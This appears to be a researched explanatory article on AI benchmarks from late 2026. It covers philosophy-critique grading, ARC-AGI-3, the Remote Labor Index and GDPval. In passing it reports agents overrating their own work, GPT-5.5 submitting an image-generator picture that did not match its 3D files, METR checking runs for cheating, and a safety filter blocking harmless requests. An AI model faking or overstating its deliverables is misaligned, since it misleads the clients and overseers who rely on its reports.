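where Δ stands for the difference between the model's rating and the human one. If the human rater found the critique too unclear to assess, only the overall score and clarity count, with equal weight. Centrality and strength appear as a product because raters often can't tell whether a critique makes a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one.

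For the mistaken critique, Opus 4 differed from the main human rater by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, and agreed on everything else. Its error was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. Average errors are much smaller. GPT-5, the best model when Cooper and colleagues ran their tests in 2025, had an average error of 0.208 on the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by only 0.139.

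Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 human ratings, so "human performance" mostly means agreement with one person. To see whether the ratings reflect more than one person's taste, up to six people rated the same 52 critiques separately, then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. They were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained. Compared with the group's final average, Cooper's first ratings had an error of 0.123, her double-checked ratings 0.077 and GPT-5's 0.169. GPT-5 was therefore not much further from the group's view than a careful person's first attempt, but double-checking brought that person's ratings much closer.

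A model could also score fairly well by recognising writing style rather than judging the critiques' quality, because the long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote themselves are almost always strong and AI-written ones are disproportionately weak. Technical settings can also lower the score. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which tested smaller models on a version of the dataset, first limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Most of Qwen3.8-27B's answers hit the limit mid-reasoning, so the researchers had to rerun it with a limit four times as high.

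### Does skill at checkable work carry over?

Models have improved very quickly at work that a program can check. Some people expect their judgment to improve in the same way, but later. Others think that training on checkable work teaches models to do only checkable work, and that improving judgment will require something else.

METR's measurements in other fields give the first view some support because they show similar exponential growth from different starting points. The 40- to 100-fold gap between software and computer use in 2025 equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. With a doubling time of seven months, computer use would be following the same path as software, three to four years behind. But the mathematics and computer-use benchmarks also have answers that a program can check. The trends therefore show that progress extends to other kinds of checkable work, but not that it extends to work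 that can't be checked automatically.

The philosophical arguments are a more direct test. Cooper and colleagues also measured how often models ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, giving errors more weight when the human scores were further apart. Random answers had an error of 0.173, and a January 2024 version of GPT-4 was barely better, at 0.152. GPT-5, from August 2025, had an error of 0.080. The error therefore fell by almost half in about a year and a half, even though no program can check these rankings. The step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in evaluation design also suggests that models are improving at work that cannot be checked automatically.

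These improvements don't have to come from training on checkable tasks, because newer models also learn from more and better text, including a lot of philosophy. Cooper and colleagues compared models with and without "thinking", the long reasoning before an answer that developers train mainly on mathematics and code. Thinking made little difference. With it, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that this reasoning training doesn't generalise to questions without a checkable answer.

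This inference has a problem. For some of the models, the comparison only switched off thinking during the answer, so both versions had been through the same training. If that training had improved the model's judgment in general, both versions would have benefited and the comparison would not have shown the improvement. OpenAI's early reasoning models also had lower errors (0.122 for o1 and 0.094 for o3) than its GPT-4o (0.146), which answers without such reasoning. These models may differ in other ways, so the results leave the question open.

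Gary Marcus argues for the second view in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, an essay from May 2026. He thinks many recent gains come from tools attached to the model, such as programs that run its code and verify the result. If so, the gains should be much smaller on tasks where there is nothing to run or verify. His example is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 fit this picture fairly well. Experts worked with the model on difficult scientific problems, and graders estimated that the same results would have taken 15 working days without it, nearly double the 8.4 days estimated for Opus 5.5. Yet Anthropic found that the model, like earlier ones, showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model was still poor at judging what was important,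 citing research that was only loosely relevant and overestimating how new a small variation on existing work was.

Real work inside AI companies may be another sign. If the length of task that models can do in real work were a fixed time behind the length they can do on benchmarks, and both were growing at the same rate, the ratio of benchmark length to real-work length would stay constant. Naam finds that this ratio grew between June and October 2026, because the length of task that OpenAI's models could reliably do for its staff increased much more slowly than the extrapolated benchmark trend. Four months of data from one company can't rule out a delay, especially since the length of the delay could change.

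Weak judgment also limits a model less when people supply the judgment. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. A researcher can choose the question and discard bad ideas while the model runs the experiments. This arrangement can be very productive, but its success is weak evidence of how the model would do if it had to choose the question itself.

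Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that much more work is needed before anyone fully understands how models do on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. One obstacle is the time that human rating takes. METR can in theory run a new model through about a thousand automatically marked attempts in a day, although checking them for cheating takes longer. A person needs 5 to 15 minutes to rate one short critique. At ten minutes each, the 1,458 ratings in the philosophy dataset would take about 240 hours, not counting time spent discussing disagreements.

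## Unfamiliar games with no instructions

Even when a task requires judgment, the agent usually knows roughly what to produce. In open-ended work, it may also have to work out what to aim for. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of short computer games, tests this ability by giving the player no rules, instructions or stated goal. A program scores every game, which avoids the difficulty of grading open-ended work.

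The ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on 25 March 2026. People scored 100% and frontier AI 0.26%, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. All three scores depend heavily on how the testers measured them.

The benchmark is based on a 2019 proposal by François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the foundation, to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A program that plays Go better than any person is highly skilled, but under this definition it isn't very intelligent if it needed an enormous amount of practice and can't learn a different game. The foundation therefore defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

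### How a game works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

In the public game cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The direction of the container determines which side gets the new colour. A pattern in the top left corner is the target, and the player has to copy it by turning and dipping in the right order. The player has to work this out without instructions. The game has six levels, and in every game the later levels build on what the player learned in the earlier ones.

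The foundation wants to test four abilities, and cd82 requires all of them. The player explores by pressing keys to see what they do, and models the game by turning those observations into a rule, here that the container's direction decides where the paint goes. To set a goal, the player has to guess that the corner pattern is something to copy. The player then plans and executes the turns and dips, correcting any that go wrong.

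The designers tried to keep out anything that prior knowledge could help with. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers also checked that the games differed. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private, harder, and deliberately unlike the public ones.

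### Counting moves

The score measures action efficiency, which is how few actions a player needs to finish a level, compared with people. The technical paper gives this formula for one level:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. If people typically need 20 actions and the agent needs 40, the ratio is 1/2 and the score is 25%. At 100 actions, five times the human baseline, the score is 4% and the testers stop the agent. An agent that needs fewer actions than people can score slightly above 100%. The paper's text gives a maximum of 115%, but the printed formula also squares the cap, which would allow 132%.

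The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second, and so on. In the seven-level game ka59, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions and never finished the second. The weights from 1 to 7 add up to 28, so the first level is worth at most 1/28 of the game, or 3.6%. Opus 4.7 scored 2.04%, which is 57% of that. A level's score is the square of the human action count divided by the system's, and the square root of 0.57 is about 0.76, so people must have needed about 0.76 × 37 = 28 actions.

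The models at launch scored below 1%, so they must have failed to finish nearly all the levels. Squaring penalizes trial and error harshly, but an agent that finished every level just within the limit would still score 4%.

The formula counts only moves in the game, not the thinking behind them. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. An agent can therefore match people on this measure while using far more resources.

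### What a human score of 100% means

To find out how people play, the foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco (its separate account of the study gives 458). They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt per game, and about ten people tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed every level.

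"Humans score 100%" therefore means that some people can solve each game, although most participants did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All 10 people who tried r11l solved it, and 8 of 11 solved cd82, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. In total, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were complete solutions. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games under the official formula. The private games are harder for people too.

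The selection of games also favours people. The foundation revised or dropped games that too few people could solve but had no such rule for AI, so the benchmark couldn't reveal games that a model can learn and people can't.

At launch, the human baseline for each level was the second-best player's result. The foundation found that this made luck too important. In at least one level, a player could make an uninformed early choice that ruled out the shortest solution. In April 2026, the foundation switched to the median result among players who finished the level. It also raised an agent's maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level wouldn't do too much damage to the score for an otherwise excellent game. Scores rose by only about half a percentage point.

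The median is an easier standard than second place, but it is still demanding because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. It can also be based on very few people. For example, only two of the 12 people who tried the public game sp80 finished its last level.

Successful attempts took people a median of 8.1 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon on software tasks METR estimated at about 12 hours, scored 0.5% on the games. How long a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI when the tasks come from a different field.

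### Why the early models got stuck

No model in the first round reached 1%. A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of the two models. AI coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't turn that into a usable rule. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never connected these actions to the pattern in the corner and scored zero.

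The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a sand simulation and another game, ls20, as Breakout. It then wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

Sometimes a model won a level despite getting the rules wrong. In the first level of ka59, Opus 4.7 incorrectly inferred that clicking teleported the active character, but the level was easy enough to finish anyway. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus 4.7 kept trying to fill targets by clicking on them.

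The two models had opposite weaknesses. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and kept it when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

OpenAI later traced some of this confusion to the test itself. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A single picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could look back over about 42 pictures at most.

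A player that forgets its reasoning after each move would probably keep reopening the same questions, as GPT-5.5 did. Forgetting is a weaker explanation for why Opus 4.7 persisted with wrong theories.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, shortens old history as in Codex. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a better result, but neither setting contains any information about the games.

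### From under 1% to 99.9%

The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and condensing long histories. ARC Prize's *Results* shows only one score per model, some from each harness, so the scores aren't always comparable. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard-harness scores for some of the newest models, taken from results the foundation released on 4 December.

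| Model | Release or test date, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April–May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, which it used in its notes to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained in its plan. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction. Another lists the order in which to extend, retract and shorten parts of a mechanism. The earlier models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had lacked this kind of explicit, reusable rule.

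Opus 5 played this way before Astra did. In July, it translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The foundation also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This kind of check can catch the mistake Opus 4.7 made in ka59, where a win hid the fact that its theory was wrong. The human testers had no such tools, so Astra's results in this run can't be compared with theirs.

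The provider adapter gives a fairer comparison, because Astra couldn't run its own code there. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that leading models tend either to fail or, once they have learned the rules, to play about as efficiently as people. It had expected models to need many more moves than people even after they learned to win.

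### Does the gap belong to the model or the harness?

Astra's two scores differ by 37 percentage points, although the model is the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the result of the benchmark's own software and criticizes OpenAI for basing its talk of an AGI era on the higher one. The argument for the lower score is that every model gets the same conditions and has to decide for itself what to write down. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way.

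But people at the test centre could remember their earlier thinking from one move to the next. OpenAI also trains and sells its models with their reasoning kept. The standard harness discards that reasoning after each move, so it partly measures how well Astra performs in an unusual situation. The higher score is a better guide to what the product can do.

Chollet accepted most of this argument in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them and the cost.

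An earlier experiment shows why he draws the line there. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its own history with code, and developed it on three public games. On a version of tr87, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation doesn't name tr87 as one of the researchers' three target games, so the harness seems to have helped with one new game and not with another. The example therefore doesn't clearly support the foundation's conclusion that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

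Astra's results at different reasoning settings suggest that lost reasoning may not fully explain the gap. In the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at "low" and 35.2% at "none". With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". A model with its reasoning switched off should have little private reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's better handling of long histories may account for much of the gain. The foundation hasn't published a test of each feature separately.

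In the standard harness, "none" did better than "low", which also suggests that memory matters. Without private reasoning, a model may do more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps for the next move.

The harness can't explain all of the progress. OpenAI's best score in the standard harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, so the models themselves must have improved a great deal. The harness still affects which model ranks higher, since Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by two with the adapters.

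### What a test shows when models pass it within six months

ARC-AGI-3's predecessors remained hard for AI systems for longer. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet wrote that the best general models scored 0% in 2020 and only 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same type. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by early December 2025 scored 37.6%, and GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026.

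The foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles helped models with both tests. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the correct solutions. After millions of such puzzles, very little in a new one is unfamiliar to the model. As evidence, the technical paper cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 identified green as colour number 3. ARC puzzles use that code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the benchmark.

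Developers could do the same with games. The private set offers some protection because it differs from the public one, but a company could still commission or generate thousands of games in a similar style, and an outside tester would have little way of knowing. Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition with a specialised system that runs offline, scoring 72.56%, according to Faisal. A score in that range therefore doesn't require one of the leading general-purpose models.

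Leading models have saturated ARC-AGI-3, but smaller models give some evidence that its games still measure something the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, tested in November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It warned at launch that a saturated benchmark wouldn't be proof of AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player who discovers a rule can rely on it for the rest of the game.

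This position is consistent, since an ability can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient. But the foundation had also treated the models' failure as evidence that AGI didn't yet exist, and in April it presented its human data as the "receipt." OpenAI's experiment weakens that evidence because some of the failure came from the harness. Low scores on the next benchmark will also need to be checked for harness effects.

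The ARC-AGI-4 benchmark is due in early 2027 and will require players to come up with new ideas. In ARC-AGI-3, players only have to discover rules and goals that a designer has already built in. In paid work, by contrast, a client may realise what they wanted only after seeing the finished product.

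## Freelance projects judged as a client would judge them

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, released it in October 2025. They bought finished projects from freelancers, gave the same assignments to AI agents, and had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the results. At launch, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3%.

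### What an agent receives, and who decides

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers. They left out physical work, work whose success shows only much later (such as moving a website up the search results), and work that judges couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They also excluded projects that depend on talking to the client or working in a team. They collected 550 old projects from 358 freelancers, paying $41 on average. Several rounds of checking left 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis.

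The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost the client $200. The average time was 28.9 hours because some projects took more than 100 hours.

Each project has a written brief, a folder of input files and a deliverable, which is the finished work the professional handed over. The agent gets the brief and the input files, along with a list of file formats that the judges' software can open. It can't ask the client anything. When it has finished, a judge opens its work next to the professional's and gives it one of three ratings:

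- 1: a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work
- 2: it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and a client would accept it
- 3: a client would accept it, and its overall quality is higher than the professional's

Three people judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent scores 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

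The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the early work was bad, which makes that figure less reassuring. Two judges who each rejected 97% of the deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time. To catch wrong acceptances, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable the judges had accepted. They expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

The standard is also one person's work. Another freelancer with the same brief might do worse, so we shouldn't assume that people would score 100%.

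### Why a client would refuse the ring

One project starts from a photograph of an engagement ring and a table of its specifications. The ring has an emerald-cut stone, a rectangle with trimmed corners, but the client wants a marquise cut, a narrow oval with pointed ends. The freelancer must deliver a new 3D model and realistic pictures (renders) of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, shows three newer models' attempts at the ring project. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than anything earlier models had produced. However, its prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, had a simple rounded shape that the Center considered low-effort and unprofessional. A client who orders a 3D model of a ring probably wants a jeweller to make it, and the jeweller would have to redo the prongs.

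A different fault appeared in an architecture project, where the agent had to use a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements to draw a floor plan with dimensions, suggest furniture layouts and render a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, but had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. The picture didn't match the design files, and the client couldn't have changed the tiles and rendered the room again. Fable 5 did best of the three models on this project, but according to the Center a client wouldn't have accepted its work as finished either.

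The agents of 2025 often failed in cruder ways. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. Typical failures included an eight-second video for a client who had ordered eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed between views. Many of these mistakes would be obvious to anyone who looked at the result, so the agents were evidently bad at checking their own work.

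The early successes included separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, making sound effects for a retro video game, designing logos and programming interactive charts. Most were cheap projects. Manus, the best agent at launch, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total price ($1,720 of $143,991).

### From six projects to 99

| Agent | Results from | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
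|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

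The November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the project counts are calculated from the percentages. With 240 projects, a score near 16% has a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points either way from chance alone. The differences between Fable 5.1, Astra and Opus 5.5 could therefore easily be luck, but Fable 5.2's lead is too large to be explained that way.

Press reports in July gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1% instead of 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges had results for only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218. Anthropic later restored access, and Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, now lists 15.80%, which fits 38 successes out of 240. The last 22 projects apparently added three successes.

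Some of the rise since 2025 may come from the harness. The first agents had at most $30 to spend on each project. They also had only an hour and little of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI. But more time and software alone didn't help much, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and completed only 3.75% of the projects.

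For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, and gave both a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing. Each agent worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound. It had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor if it needed one. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which cost more per word. The agents still lacked some tools, since Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux.

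The Center also added a critic, a second agent that opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back with objections. The first agent revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. According to the Center, agents tend to overrate their own work, and the critic helped a larger budget produce better results.

Because the Center changed the models and the harness at the same time, the July scores can't show how much each contributed. But Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 using the same tools, so the model clearly matters a great deal.

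Better 3D design seems a more likely explanation for the jump to 41.3% than better control of the computer. Design and 3D work make up a good part of the RLI. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Fable 5.2 scored 83% with tools, against 65% for the best earlier Claude model, according to Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). On OSWorld 2.1, which tests computer use, it scored 89.3% with partial credit, barely above Opus 5.5's 87.2%. Mowshowitz thinks the RLI result alone shows that the model can do tasks that were previously impossible for AI.

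### What the work costs

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much cheaper the 240 projects would become if clients used an agent wherever it succeeded at a lower price. They call this "autoflation":

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful cost of each project) / (sum of the human costs)

Suppose two projects cost $200 and $600 when people do them, and an agent completes the $200 project for $50 but fails at the other. The cheapest total is then $50 + $600 = $650 instead of $800, a saving of about 19%.

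This formula leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. If the failed attempt also cost $50, the client would pay $700 and save 12.5%. The difference can be very large when the automation rate is low. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in AI fees, more than the average of $633 for a human freelancer. The $950 is an upper limit, since the Center set the budget so that most projects would cost less than $150.

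### Why people still do the judging

A person takes 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable, and every project needs three judges, so judging one agent's 240 projects takes about 137 hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an AI judge that opens both deliverables in the proper programs and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The Center adjusted the AI judge on four earlier models until it accepted about 3% of their work, close to the human judges' 3.3%.

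The AI judge accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33%. For GPT-5.5, it accepted about 43 projects when only 15 were good enough, so at least 28 of those acceptances were wrong.

The Center's explanation is that judging a 3D model requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes. An AI judge that can't reliably do this sees only a good picture. As agents get better at producing good pictures, such a judge will accept more of their work, whether or not the 3D files have improved.

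The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can still help track progress. But the critic agent probably has the same weakness. The fake bathroom was GPT-5.5's final version, so either the critic missed the problem or the budget ran out before the agent fixed it.

### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizon works only if longer tasks are harder for AI. The RLI records how long each professional worked, so the Center for AI Safety could test this assumption on other kinds of work. It grouped the projects by length and found that the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

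If a model completes about 16% of both the short and the long projects, it has no time horizon, because there is no project length at which it succeeds half the time. Horizons measured on software tasks also don't predict success on these projects. Opus 4.6 completed 4.2% of all RLI projects, though its horizon of about 12 hours would suggest success on roughly half of those of median length.

One reason is that people spend hours on things that a program can do quickly. Brand and Burnham concluded from the public examples that many projects take so long because they involve many fiddly details. A 3D model of a set of earbuds with five short animations took the freelancer 60 hours, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" took 30. The Center reports that current models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. But they can't do some jobs that are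 quick for a professional, such as writing down the notes of a recording or playtesting a real-time game.

The flat line does not rule out a decline. Fable 5 had only 38 successes, and splitting them into several groups leaves too few in each to detect a mild decline. Mixing different kinds of work can also hide one. For example, an agent might complete 30% of short animation projects and 20% of long ones, but only 5% of short music projects and 2% of long ones. If four-fifths of the short projects are music and four-fifths of the long ones are animation, its overall success rate rises from 10% on short projects to about 16% on long ones, even though longer projects are harder in both fields.

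So length may still be a good measure of difficulty within one field, as it broadly is in software, but it doesn't work across fields because the kind of work matters more.

### The same model at 71% and 2.5%

OpenAI's GDPval also measures paid work, with very different results. OpenAI picked 44 occupations that involve a lot of computer work from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. One task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment, and another is to answer a question about a government savings plan. Experts compare the AI's work with a human expert's and choose the better one or call it a tie. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The agents it tests have to find what they need among many irrelevant files.

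Brand and Burnham compared the three tests in February 2026:

| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 past freelance projects | 1,320 tasks written by experts | 480 tasks written by experts |
| Usual output | images, video, audio, 3D models | office documents | a text answer |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | people, using a professional's work | people, using an expert's work | an AI model, using a checklist |
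| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI, although at different reasoning settings. Both tests count the share of tasks on which people judge the AI's work at least as good as a professional's, so the scoring rule can't explain much of this difference. Task length is also a poor explanation, because scores on the RLI vary little with project length. The most likely cause is the type of output required. Models are much better at writing a report than at making a video or a 3D model, and the RLI contains mostly visual and audio work because judges had to be able to inspect the results on a screen.

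APEX-Agents shows that text output doesn't guarantee a high score. Its tasks take people less time than those in the other two benchmarks, but its developers revised the tasks to make them harder for models, and the agents have to find the relevant documents first. Brand and Burnham also suspect that its awkward set of 79 tools lowered the models' scores.

For newer models, the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares two models' work. Models are rated against each other with Elo scores, as in chess, so the ratings don't show how they compare with people. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 1861 on the second version of GDPval-AA, more than 100 points above Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

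Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many RLI projects as Opus 5.5, but Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 is still ahead on GDPval-AA. If all paid work lay on a single scale of difficulty, the same models should lead every test, apart from chance. GDPval-AA's use of an AI judge may partly explain the different ranking, since OpenAI found that its own automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with each other.

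GPT-6 Astra's results show how much partial credit matters. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks with checkable results, Astra passed 42.6% of the tasks but had an overall score of 73.1%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 earned an average of 65% of the available points on Epoch AI's own work tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The RLI gives no partial credit, so a ring with a beautiful band but bad prongs would earn nothing on it, though it would earn most of the points on a checklist. Astra scored 20.8% on the RLI, and Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%.

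Safety filters can also lower some scores. Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a stricter cybersecurity filter that also blocked some harmless programming requests. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back*, the model's score on a software test fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, while its results on professional services hardly changed.

### High scores and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham argue that even near-perfect scores on these tests wouldn't mean AI could replace the people who do such work. For each task, the agent gets one fixed set of instructions and submits its work once. Employees have to find out what a client or manager wants, respond to feedback, and keep their company's policies and plans in mind. If agents did very well on the tests, people would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

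This argument is strongest for office jobs. Freelance projects are more self-contained, as Brand and Burnham accept, so a high RLI score would be better evidence that an AI system can do a freelancer's work than a high GDPval score would be that it can do an office worker's. But the RLI also simplifies freelancing. The freelancers supplied the briefs along with their finished work, and Mazeika and colleagues asked them for anything that was missing. A brief could therefore include details that the freelancer had learned from the client only during the project.

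Mazeika and colleagues think a very high score would have wider consequences, because an AI system that could do all current remote work, without special training for the test, would probably have general skills that it could also use in new jobs. Calculators, by contrast, replaced people who did sums but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. Mazeika and colleagues concede that even a model that scored 100% might do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out, such as tutoring and managing projects.

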